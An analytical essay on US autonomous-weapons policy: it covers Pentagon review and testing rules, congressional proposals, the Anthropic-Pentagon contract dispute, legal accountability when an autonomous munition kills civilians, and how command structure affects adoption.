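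The MQ-8C Fire Scout shows how slowly the ordinary process can move. Northrop Grumman made this uncrewed reconnaissance helicopter by putting the controls of an earlier model into a commercial airframe, the Bell 407. The Navy awarded the contract in April 2012, and the helicopter first flew in October 2013, but the Navy did not declare it ready for operations until June 2019 and first deployed it at the end of 2021. Senior review cannot explain the delay, because the helicopter entered service unarmed and the directive does not apply to unarmed aircraft. Testing was probably only part of the cause, since money and the availability of ships also affect such schedules. Still, if a reconnaissance helicopter with a proven airframe took seven years, a commander who wants new recognition software this month has reason to see the whole purchasing system as a bigger obstacle than the directive.

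Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's sponsors would judge how well it works. Under the directive, the office oversees the standards for operational tests of autonomous weapons and has a seat on the working group. It approves the test plans of major programmes and of any others placed under its oversight. A cheap drone might fall into neither group, in which case the Army would still have to test it rigorously, but Army testers would do the work and Army officials would judge the results.

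In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from about 94 to 46 and give up its contractors. He called some of its functions redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

The cuts do not change the directive, and removing duplicate work could get useful weapons to troops sooner. But recognition software must be retested whenever it changes, so the demand for testers will grow as the services buy more of it. With fewer people, the office will probably have to examine fewer weapons or examine each one less closely. The services will keep testing, but they have a stake in the results.

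### Who can change these rules

Pentagon policy sets most of the reviews the drone must pass before it is fielded. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the current directive in 2023, and her successors can replace it without asking Congress.

The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 September but had not become public by early December, so no change is known in which weapons need review or who approves them. The department may have finished a text without releasing it. A 2023 law requires it to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, but it does not have to tell anyone else. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the yearly updates required by the order put the policy on a fixed cycle for the first time, and argues for treating the AI-driven kill chain as a weapon system. The review might then have to cover both the drone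 and the software that suggested which square of farmland to search.

Senator Ruben Gallego was worried about the short deadline and wrote to the department to ask how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops (Gallego, 2026). He also wrote that a mistaken attack could lead an allied government to restrict American use of its bases or airspace, which gives an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into making one. The directive already requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", so his concern is mainly that the department will rush these tests.

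Congress has mostly asked for information so far. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the department to notify Congress when it waives the directive's review of an autonomous weapon. LawAI, a research institute, lists this provision among the act's most important measures on AI. Under it, the committees will learn when the deputy secretary sends the Army's drone to a war without senior review, but they cannot stop it.

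In June 2026 several senators proposed going further. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Senate Armed Services Committee then added a broader framework to its version of the bill. The framework drew mainly on a proposal by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee approved the $1.14 trillion bill 18 to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

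As Liang describes it, the framework would write the existing senior review into law, so that a deputy secretary could no longer abolish it by signing a new directive. It would also spell out what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The framework would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

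These conditions could cause serious trouble for the Army's drone. An operator can stop it while the link works, but the Army is buying it for the times when the link is down. If "supervision" means that a person must be able to step in throughout the flight, the drone is illegal. It passes if it only needs the equipment for supervision, but then the condition adds little when the link is down, which is when it matters most. Lawyers would probably argue for this looser reading, because the same committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The record of targeting data would be useful under either reading if someone could recover it after the drone detonated.

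The House committee's much shorter version directed the Pentagon to update its policies and consider many of the same issues, but let it decide most of the content. Price (2026) reports in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that Congress was still considering safeguards in October.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on the test office's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports, regional test hubs, an alternative testing route for selected programmes, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. No heading in the bill's titles on procurement or on research and testing mentions human judgment, senior review or a record of failures. Negotiators may still have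 kept the Senate's framework, because Congress often places rules on AI much later in these bills. The 2026 act, for example, created its AI steering committee in section 1535. The Senate's conditions should count as proposals unless they appear in an act the president has signed.

Under the directive, requests for approval come from the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now wants a separate Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work by October 2027. A revised directive would have to specify whether the new command can sponsor its own weapons.

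### Anthropic's refusal

A company can also try to limit how an army uses its product by putting conditions in the contract. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In January 2026 Hegseth required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, and the negotiations failed.

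Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without a person in control, and that using them this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for national defence. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to use Claude in either of the ways Anthropic feared. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

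The two sides were closer on autonomous weapons than the quarrel suggested, since the directive already requires a weapon's software to pass realistic tests. They disagreed about who should guarantee this. No US law bans autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" would include the Army's drone as soon as senior officials approved it or the deputy secretary waived their review. Putting Anthropic's condition in a contract would have protected it from changes in Pentagon policy, and the president ordered a rewrite of the directive a few months later. But voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, while neither has much say over a company's terms of use. Commanders also have good reason not to depend on software whose maker might object in the middle of a war.

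On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security and to bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Liang calls these actions against an American technology company unprecedented.

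The Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough grounds to conclude that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a national security risk of the kind the law covers, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

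The appeals ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further appeal, and no later decision appears to be public as of early December. The court considered whether the Pentagon could treat the company as a risk and left open the technical question of whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets.

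The June order makes it harder for other suppliers to keep this kind of control. It directs agencies to write contracts that stop companies from disabling or degrading important systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against the order's policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The firm that wrote the recognition software for the Army's drone could still turn down the work, but after delivery it would need federal approval to switch the software off, even if it objected to where the Army was sending the drone.

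## Who is held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people?

Suppose a colonel wants to stop supplies reaching an enemy brigade. Aerial photographs show military trucks using a country road at night, so at two in the morning the colonel launches a loitering munition over a five-kilometre stretch of it. The munition has half an hour to find and attack a military truck, and it has no radio link, so nobody can call it off. It comes across a bus carrying factory workers, classifies the bus as a truck and dives into it, killing twenty people.

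Whether anyone is held responsible for these deaths depends mostly on what the colonel knew and checked before the launch. In several versions of the scenario nobody has committed a crime, and in one of them nobody has broken the law at all. Often nobody is held responsible for deaths caused by human error either, so autonomy is only part of the problem.

### What the law requires of the colonel

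Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires weapons reviews, also contains the main rules on attacks. The United States is not a party to it but accepts the basic rules as binding customary law.

The rule of distinction allows armies to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, so a colonel may attack army trucks but not civilian buses. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* stresses that this rule governs how people use weapons, and that the possibility of a mistake alone does not make a weapon unlawful. But an attack is unlawful if nobody directs it at a specific military objective.

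Under the rule of proportionality, a commander may not attack a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The comparison uses what the commander could expect at the time, so twenty civilian deaths do not prove that an attack was unlawful, and an attack on a busy road may be unlawful even if it kills nobody.

An attacker must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to check that the target is military, choosing weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The crew of a piloted drone can do much of this in the final minutes, but the colonel has to do nearly all of it before the launch.

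Suppose tests show that the munition mistakes one bus in 50 for a truck. If one bus uses the road between two and half past two, the chance that the munition attacks it is about 2 per cent. If ten buses use the road in half an hour of the morning rush, the chance that it attacks at least one is about 18 per cent. The law sets no acceptable percentage, but a colonel who never asked about buses would struggle to show that he or she did everything feasible.

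Courts judge such decisions on the information reasonably available at the time. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general whose troops devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet forces were close behind. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge because what he knew could honestly have led him to that belief. The colonel would have a similar defence if testers had never seen the munition confuse a bus with a truck and the bus was on an unexpected diversion.

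### Command responsibility

A commander who breaks these rules has not necessarily committed a war crime. Prosecutors usually have to prove intent or, in some courts, recklessness, which means seeing a risk and accepting it. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. If the colonel knew that the road was full of buses and that the munition often attacked them, a prosecutor could argue that the launch was reckless. The International Criminal Court's usual standard of "intent and knowledge" would be harder to meet.

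Command responsibility applies when a commander lets subordinates commit crimes. The commander must have had effective control over them, known or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a military commander meets the knowledge requirement if they "should have known" about the crimes. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required the commander to have had information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, such as a report that a platoon had beaten prisoners the week before.

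In 1945, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for his troops' atrocities in the Philippines, although no direct evidence linked him to them. Later tribunals have refused to hold commanders liable simply because of their position.

In a 2015 report, Human Rights Watch argued that the doctrine fails at almost every step for fully autonomous weapons. The munition has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime for which the colonel could share the blame. The colonel does not know that it is about to attack a bus, because it does not report its target. Without a link to the munition, the colonel has no effective control over it and cannot stop the attack, and no one can punish a machine afterwards.

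If the munition hit a second bus a week later, the colonel would have had a warning. Human Rights Watch asks whether one weapon's mistake puts commanders on notice about every weapon of the same make, and whether one kind of mistake is a warning of other kinds. It fears that before any warning, a weapon could kill unlawfully again and again while nobody was liable. Unlike soldiers from the same platoon, who may behave quite differently from one another, munitions with the same software will tend to make the same mistakes, so a warning about one should count as a warning about all of them.

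*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) rejects the argument that a commander who knows a system's documented capabilities "should have known" what it would do. It adds that the delay between approving an attack and carrying it out allows the commander to disclaim knowledge of what the system did. Both points are convincing when nobody had seen the failure before, but much weaker if the commander had been given a test report that included the system's error rate for buses.

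Command responsibility may be the wrong doctrine, because it covers crimes by subordinates, and an autonomous weapon is more like an artillery shell, which cannot commit a crime. On that view, the commander who used the weapon is directly responsible for using it. Human Rights Watch considered this argument and replied that an operator who neither intended nor foresaw the deaths would still escape conviction. That is correct, but the same is true of an officer who mistakenly gives a howitzer crew the wrong coordinates.

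### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) described a "responsibility gap", in which no person can fairly be blamed for a harm. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the pilot is an AI.

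Sparrow's main premise is that an army can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for the people it kills. He argues that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. The premise also has a practical basis, because nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the people who committed them. Sparrow accepts that nobody may be responsible for a freak accident, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

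He then considers who might take the blame. The programmers are not at fault if they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned from experience and acts in ways they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander accepted a risk by sending the machine, but the more it chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for those choices. The machine cannot take the blame because punishment requires a capacity to suffer. If nobody can fairly be held responsible, using the weapon is unethical.

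Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but understand too little to deserve punishment for what they do.

The bus does not fit this argument well. Sparrow accepts that launching a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. The munition has no aims of its own. It made an error in comparing an image with patterns that engineers had trained it to recognise, so the colonel is responsible by Sparrow's reasoning.

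Sparrow's argument is also vague on a crucial point. It depends on a degree of independence beyond which a commander is no longer responsible, but he leaves the sense in which a machine "could" attack something else "somewhat mysterious". People are often responsible for risks they create through things they do not control. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though the dog chose whom to bite. A weapon that planned its own operations for several days would be closer to Sparrow's case than the munition is, but an officer who launched it knowing how unpredictable it was would still be to blame.

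### Responsibility for the launch

Several of Sparrow's critics place responsibility with the people who decide to use the weapon. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that in almost all cases someone is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy it and for what follows. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, spreads responsibility across the whole chain of command. In the case of the bus, that could include the general who decided where such munitions may fly and the staff who told the colonel that the road was empty.

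In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the American military lawyers Cherry and Johnson compare the limits programmed into an autonomous system with the orders a Marine commander gives a platoon. Both set bounds but leave some freedom in how to do the job. The comparison works well until something goes wrong, because a court can try a marine who shoots at a bus but cannot try an autonomous system.

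Wood (2026) explains how somebody can control a weapon that nobody is watching. In one example, a soldier sends out an anti-tank weapon at night to reduce the risk that it mistakes bulldozers for tanks. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood argues, the soldier was still in control, just as a soldier who throws a grenade into a building controls the grenade without knowing everyone who is inside. Limits on place, time and type of target make the weapon "will-extending", meaning it carries out its user's intention.

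This requires a competent user who knows which things the weapon tends to confuse. Wood also assumes that users act in good faith and rules out weapons that keep learning after launch.

On Wood's account, if the colonel had read the test results and checked the traffic, the colonel controlled the munition and is responsible for taking a known risk. That does not make the colonel guilty, because the risk may have been reasonable. If the colonel had no idea that the munition confused buses with trucks, the munition was not really extending the colonel's will. Much of the responsibility then belongs to whoever left the warning out of the manual or let an untrained officer launch the weapon.

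Wood is more worried about software that recommends targets, because people may defer to it and stop using their own judgment. An officer who approved names from Lavender in seconds could be easier to blame than the colonel, even though the officer had thought much less about who would die.

### Making the state pay

None of these replies gives the passengers' families a remedy. A claim against the state looks more promising because it does not depend on finding a guilty person. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on when states are responsible for breaking international law. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) applies these articles to weapons that use AI. An army is part of the state, so the state must make reparation if its army breaks international law. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*,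 concludes that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but raises no unique problem for state responsibility. SIPRI (2022), a Stockholm research institute, treats the two as complementary ways to prevent an accountability gap.

In her 2016 article *War Torts*, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed making states liable for serious violations of the law of war involving autonomous weapons, even if no person acted wilfully. The Industrial Revolution led to modern tort law, which makes people and companies pay for harm even if nobody deserves prison, and she argues that autonomous weapons call for something similar. The obvious alternative, making negligence a war crime, could turn a great many commanders into criminals because accidental killing is so common in war. Prosecutors would then have to choose which commanders to charge, probably for political reasons.

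This kind of liability would help the families if the colonel had never checked for buses, because that would breach the duty to take precautions. It would not help them if the colonel had done everything feasible, because an honest and reasonable mistake may not break any rule. A later article also called *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) addresses the wider problem that no person or state is liable for lawful, unintended harm to civilians, however many people it kills. Crootof now proposes an international system in which states would pay for lawful harm too. The families would then receive compensation whether or not the colonel had taken precautions, but the states that fight most often have the least reason to agree to such a system.

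At present, victims' families who sued in an American court would almost certainly lose. Human Rights Watch explains that the government is immune from suits over its policy choices, combat and events abroad. Manufacturers are often also protected if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the company did not hide a known danger.

These protections have already defeated claims over a highly automated weapon system. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, which had the Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. American courts dismissed relatives' suits against the government and the manufacturers. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, without admitting liability, to settle a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice.

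### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

An American AC-130 gunship destroyed a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders in the Afghan city of Kunduz. The charity counted 24 patients, 14 staff and four caretakers killed, according to Stars and Stripes' *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan* (2016). The crew had meant to hit an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away, The Hill reported.

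Many people contributed to the mistake. The gunship left in a hurry to help troops under fire, so the crew did not get a full briefing or the list of protected sites. Its communications equipment failed in flight. After someone fired a missile at the gunship, the crew moved several miles away, which made the targeting equipment less accurate. When they entered the coordinates of the intended building, the equipment pointed to an open field. They looked nearby for a building that matched the description they had received from the ground, and chose the hospital.

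The American commander who approved the attack could not see either building. About a minute before firing, the crew sent headquarters the coordinates of the hospital. Headquarters had the list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed that the hospital was on it. The attack lasted about half an hour. Doctors Without Borders reached American officers by phone during that time, but the officers did not realise what was happening in time to stop it.

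General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said that equipment failures and human error had contributed, compounded by the stress of combat (Garamone, 2016, *Centcom Commander*). He said that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict (quoted in Lincoln Daily News). But he denied that this was a war crime, saying that nobody had known the building was a hospital.

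The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) pointed out that recklessness can be enough for some war crimes, so a lack of intent does not settle the matter. Whether anyone was reckless depends on what each person noticed and ignored, such as the equipment pointing at a field. The Pentagon rejected calls for an independent inquiry and made that judgement about its own people.

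The US military disciplined 16 people over the strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Afghanistan but court-martialled none of them, RFE/RL reported. Stars and Stripes reported that a general lost command. DW's *US military* (2016) reported that all 16 received letters of reprimand that would effectively end their careers. That seems exaggerated, because Bangor Daily News' *Strike on Doctors Without Borders hospital in Afghanistan* (2016) describes penalties as light as formal counselling and says their effects on careers would vary. American military law includes offences that do not require proof of a war crime, such as dereliction of duty and killing through culpable negligence, so the absence of charges was at least partly the military's choice.

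Human Rights Watch contrasts autonomous weapons with human soldiers, who can face trial for crimes that their commanders had no reason to expect. The Kunduz strike is a closer comparison for the bus because nobody there meant to kill civilians. The people involved lost promotions but did not go to prison, and after the 2021 Kabul drone strike nobody was even reprimanded. Human control led to little criminal accountability in either case.

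The Kunduz strike left people who could explain what they had seen and why they fired. Investigators of the bus attack would have the launch settings, the test reports and whatever the colonel knew about traffic. They could discipline the colonel for skipping a check, as the military disciplined people after Kunduz. But the munition destroyed itself, so they might never learn why the software mistook the bus for a truck, or whether it would make the same mistake again.

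An autonomous weapon might also have avoided the Kunduz mistake, since engineers can load a list of protected sites into its memory and block attacks on them. But someone would have to load the list before launch, and nobody did that for the gunship.

### Does fear of blame slow adoption?

How blame is assigned could slow adoption or speed it up. Officers might refuse to launch a weapon whose mistakes would end their careers, or they might welcome one that spreads the blame so widely that nobody is punished.

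There is some evidence of caution. When Sparrow contacted the manager of the US Army's plan for a largely robotic ground force, the manager quickly insisted that people would approve any use of lethal force. The South Korean maker of the Super aEgis II, a gun turret, originally designed it to fire by itself but added human safeguards because customers asked for them. These cases do not show that anybody feared blame, since a customer may want a person in control simply to make the gun less likely to shoot the wrong people.

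The argument that diffuse blame makes autonomous weapons attractive is mostly theoretical. Bellaby argues in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that complex machine learning makes a weapon appear to make its own decisions, which creates an illusion that its operators are not responsible. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses information theory to estimate how much a person contributes to an outcome, and finds that the share is often low even when the person has important tasks. If so, operators who feel less responsible may be partly right.

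Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that colonial wars and genocides relied on sorting people into categories and on systems in which no one person felt responsible, and that autonomous weapons intensify both. One of their examples is the British campaign in the Second Boer War, which measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. This is good evidence that organisations can make killing easier for the people who do it, but weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, which the British did not have.

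An Israeli officer who worked with Lavender said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier. The officer was describing the experience of approving targets, not the army's motive for adopting the program, which was reportedly a shortage of staff. American generals also seem to care more about speed and numbers than about blame. Renic and Schwarz quote General John Murray, who asked in 2021 whether a person could make 100 separate decisions about a swarm of attacking robots, and whether a human in the loop was necessary at all.

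Autonomous weapons probably appeal more to defence ministries than to the officers who fear being blamed for using them. At Kunduz the blame was shared among 16 people, many of whom could point to someone else's error. In the bus case, the most visible human decision is the colonel's choice of road and hour, so the colonel has more reason to worry than the pilot of a crewed aircraft would. Courts rarely make a ministry pay compensation, and it can blame the deaths on a technical fault, so ministries may buy weapons that their officers hesitate to use. This is a guess, because there is little direct evidence about what officers fear.

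An army that wanted its officers to launch such weapons more freely could give them a list of checks and promise not to punish anyone who completed it. The colonel would then be safe from punishment after checking the error rate and the bus timetable, and the headquarters that wrote the list would become responsible for any remaining risk.

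## Does a centralised chain of command slow adoption or encourage it?

An officer working through a checklist from headquarters and a munition following its settings both act for a distant superior. Economists call the superior a principal and the officer or munition an agent. The agent is closer to events and usually has more information about them, but may misinterpret the task. A human agent may also have different goals, such as to be promoted or to get home alive. The superior can respond by choosing agents carefully, writing rules for them, monitoring them, or making the decision personally.

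Suppose a general wants to destroy enemy guns behind a ridge. The general could send a captain's company to find and attack them, watch a drone crew's video and approve each strike personally, or launch autonomous drones over the area, set to attack only artillery. The general will use the autonomous drones only if the general prefers them and the army has supplied them. A centralised chain of command can make one of these conditions more likely and the other less likely.

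### Vetoes, control and trust

Hierarchy may slow adoption because many people can block the drones. Before the drones reach the general, people have to pay for them, test them, write rules for their use and train soldiers to launch them. If six offices each have a veto and each agrees nine times out of ten, the drones get through only about half the time. The offices also have more incentive to delay than to approve. Approving a drone that attacks American soldiers may end an officer's career, but an officer who asks for another six months of study rarely suffers. Even if soldiers die because they lacked the drone, nobody can tell which deaths it would have prevented.

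Senior officers also built their careers on older weapons. Steckler quotes Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the US Army's aviation centre in 2016, dismissing the idea of investing in more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

But a hierarchy also has people who can approve a new technology for everyone below them. *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021), a study for the Australian Army, cites research on both effects. Reactionary senior officers sometimes blocked new technology in the US Army during the Civil War and the Second World War. In more recent cases, reform-minded senior commanders were pivotal to changes in doctrine, while junior officers were often too busy learning their trade to care much about innovation. The argument from vetoes is therefore strongest where authority is divided, since a general who controls every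 office might get drones sooner than one who has to bargain with them.

The opposite theory is that a headquarters that wants tight control should welcome autonomous weapons because it distrusts its own people. A captain may panic, or fire on a farmhouse out of anger. The drones' software has no fear or ambition, and headquarters can write one set of rules for every drone in the army.

Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, give the best historical support for this theory. They argue that modern networks can turn a commander from a coach who guides a team into a chess player who moves the pieces. When Germany invaded France in 1940, its 7th Panzer Division had considerable freedom, and headquarters lacked the technology to control it in detail. In 2003 the entire chain of command watched from afar as the US 1st Marine Division advanced through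 Iraq. In Afghanistan the theatre commander often held the power to approve targets, even when a squad or platoon carried out the operation. Simonetti and Tripodi expect automation to push decisions further up, because fighting will become too fast for each level to consult the next. They also worry that leaders will treat AI as an "oracle" and stop listening to experienced staff.

This shows that technology can make command more centralised, but not that centralised commands adopt autonomous weapons, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. Once drones lose their link, a general can neither see what they are doing nor direct them. A headquarters that wants control can be expected to prefer remotely piloted drones as long as the link works, and to consider autonomous ones mainly when the alternative is a captain who is also out of contact. Centralised control is therefore a better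 reason to buy networks and targeting software than to buy weapons that choose their own targets. Haas and Fischer also expected leaders' attachment to central control to hold back the adoption of such weapons.

Some officers think armies already know how to delegate to machines. Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls mission command "a wise approach" to using these weapons. American doctrine at the time listed seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. On this view, a general would treat drones much like a new lieutenant, finding out what they can do, giving them a task with limits, accepting a known risk and remaining the person who decided. If Michael is right, an army whose generals are used to delegating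 should adopt autonomous weapons more easily than one whose generals approve everything.

Some of the seven principles apply well to drones. Testers can measure the drones' competence, and the general can set limits and accept risk, much as Cherry and Johnson suggested when they compared programmed limits with a platoon's orders. Shared understanding and disciplined initiative are harder to apply. If the guns have moved into a hospital courtyard, the captain will probably hold fire because the captain knows why the general wanted them destroyed and what the general would not accept, while the drones have only the order. Mission command gives the general a good way to write that order, but it normally relies on a subordinate who can tell when the order no longer makes sense.

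Michael treats trust as the central factor, and there is a little evidence on it. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed American troops who direct air strikes from the ground. According to Michael, they found that these troops saw drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but that those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. The survey covered drones with human pilots, so the same troops might trust autonomous ones even less. Experience may also have less effect than the survey suggests, because troops who already liked drones may have worked with them more.

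### Adoption capacity

Michael Horowitz's theory of military adoption applies to armies of any command style. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on the Pentagon's autonomy directive, argued that a new way of fighting requires both money and organisational change, which includes retraining people, breaking up old units, creating new careers and rewriting doctrine. An army's adoption capacity is its ability to meet both requirements, and an army that can meet only one will adopt late, badly or not at all.

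Aircraft carriers cost a lot of money and place heavy demands on an organisation, which helps to explain why so few navies operate them well. Suicide bombing costs very little but also places heavy demands on an organisation. One of Horowitz's examples is the Provisional IRA, an established group with settled methods that never adopted suicide bombing.

Small drones with terminal guidance are relatively cheap, at a few hundred dollars for a guidance module. On Horowitz's theory, the obstacle to adoption in the United States should be reorganising a large, old and successful force around them, not the cost. A poorer army with less to reorganise could adopt them faster.

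Neads and colleagues add that officers' beliefs affect how they judge the costs and benefits. In 1940 French tanks were in many respects technically better than German ones, but French officers saw little value in preparing for an armoured offensive because they doubted that short-service conscripts could carry one out. Between the wars, by contrast, the newly founded Irish army embraced British-style mechanisation, which it could hardly afford, because the idea suited its picture of itself as a professional force.

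The theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. If an army adopts slowly, an observer can always conclude that it lacked organisational capacity. To test the theory, researchers have to identify the organisational obstacle from evidence other than the slow adoption itself, and show that it caused the delay.

### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research institute GovAI, has made the fullest recent attempt to do this for American drones. He drew on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, defence companies and universities. He sorted what slows the adoption of autonomous drones into eight groups, which he says often overlap.

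He doesn't measure how much delay each barrier causes or sort the barriers by whether the chain of command causes them. As a rough test of the latter, the last column below shows whether the defence secretary could remove each barrier he cites by giving an order.

| Barrier | An example from Steckler | Could an order remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Uncrewed ships struggle to detect whales, because engineers have too little data to train them | No |
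| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as accessories to helicopters | Partly |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared the purchase of one loitering munition | Mostly |
| Political obstacles | Congressional committees keep blocking the retirement of the Global Hawk, an ageing surveillance drone | No |
| Industrial challenges | American manufacturers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | No |
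| Testing and evaluation | THAAD, a missile defence system, began tests in 1995 and reached the field in 2008 | An order could skip the tests but not fix the faults |
| Integration | Air traffic controllers have no good way to keep large numbers of drones clear of aircraft and artillery fire | Partly |
| Oversight | Crews wait for clearance to fire | Yes, within the law |

Only the last barrier comes mainly from the chain of command that approves strikes. Culture and bureaucracy come from a different hierarchy, the one that promotes officers and buys equipment. An army could speed up either hierarchy without changing the other.

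### A drone that nobody wanted

Steckler's longest case is the pairing of Apache attack helicopters with drones. The pairing began well in Iraq in 2006, when a unit called Task Force ODIN teamed Apaches with armed and unarmed drones and kept changing its equipment and methods as it learned. The colonel who commanded the brigade flying the drones said missions succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95 per cent when they worked as a team.

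In 2014 the Army began putting Apaches and RQ-7 Shadow drones under one command. The Shadow was an ageing reconnaissance drone that had served infantry brigades well. The Army chose it partly because it was familiar and partly because an Apache pilot could control it from the cockpit. The Shadow was supposed to take over from retired scout helicopters, finding and marking targets while the Apache stayed behind cover.

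The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Apache crews were already busy enough without having to troubleshoot a drone. Units started leaving their Shadows at home when they deployed. Jim Lollar, a former operator, told Steckler that the infantry had seen the drone as a "valued asset" and the aviators as "just a liability".

The Army nevertheless kept the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It named Steckler's own squadron the top aviation battalion of 2021, in part for its commitment to the pairing. In 2024 it was still publishing papers praising the idea, months after announcing it would end the programme.

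This is poor evidence that hierarchy prevents adoption, because the Army adopted the Shadow promptly and kept it for a decade. The hierarchy failed to find out that the drone did not work. Units knew, but the Army rewarded those that reported success, and company commanders had no reliable way to pass bad news upwards. An army with this problem could adopt a bad autonomous weapon quickly and keep it for years. Steckler proposes anonymous reporting, so that soldiers can say a system is failing without risking their careers.

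The Shadow was neither armed nor autonomous, so the case is better evidence of how the Army learns than of how it regards machines that select targets. Steckler also took part in the programme he criticises, so he knows it unusually well, but other squadrons may have had better experiences with it.

### Waiting for clearance

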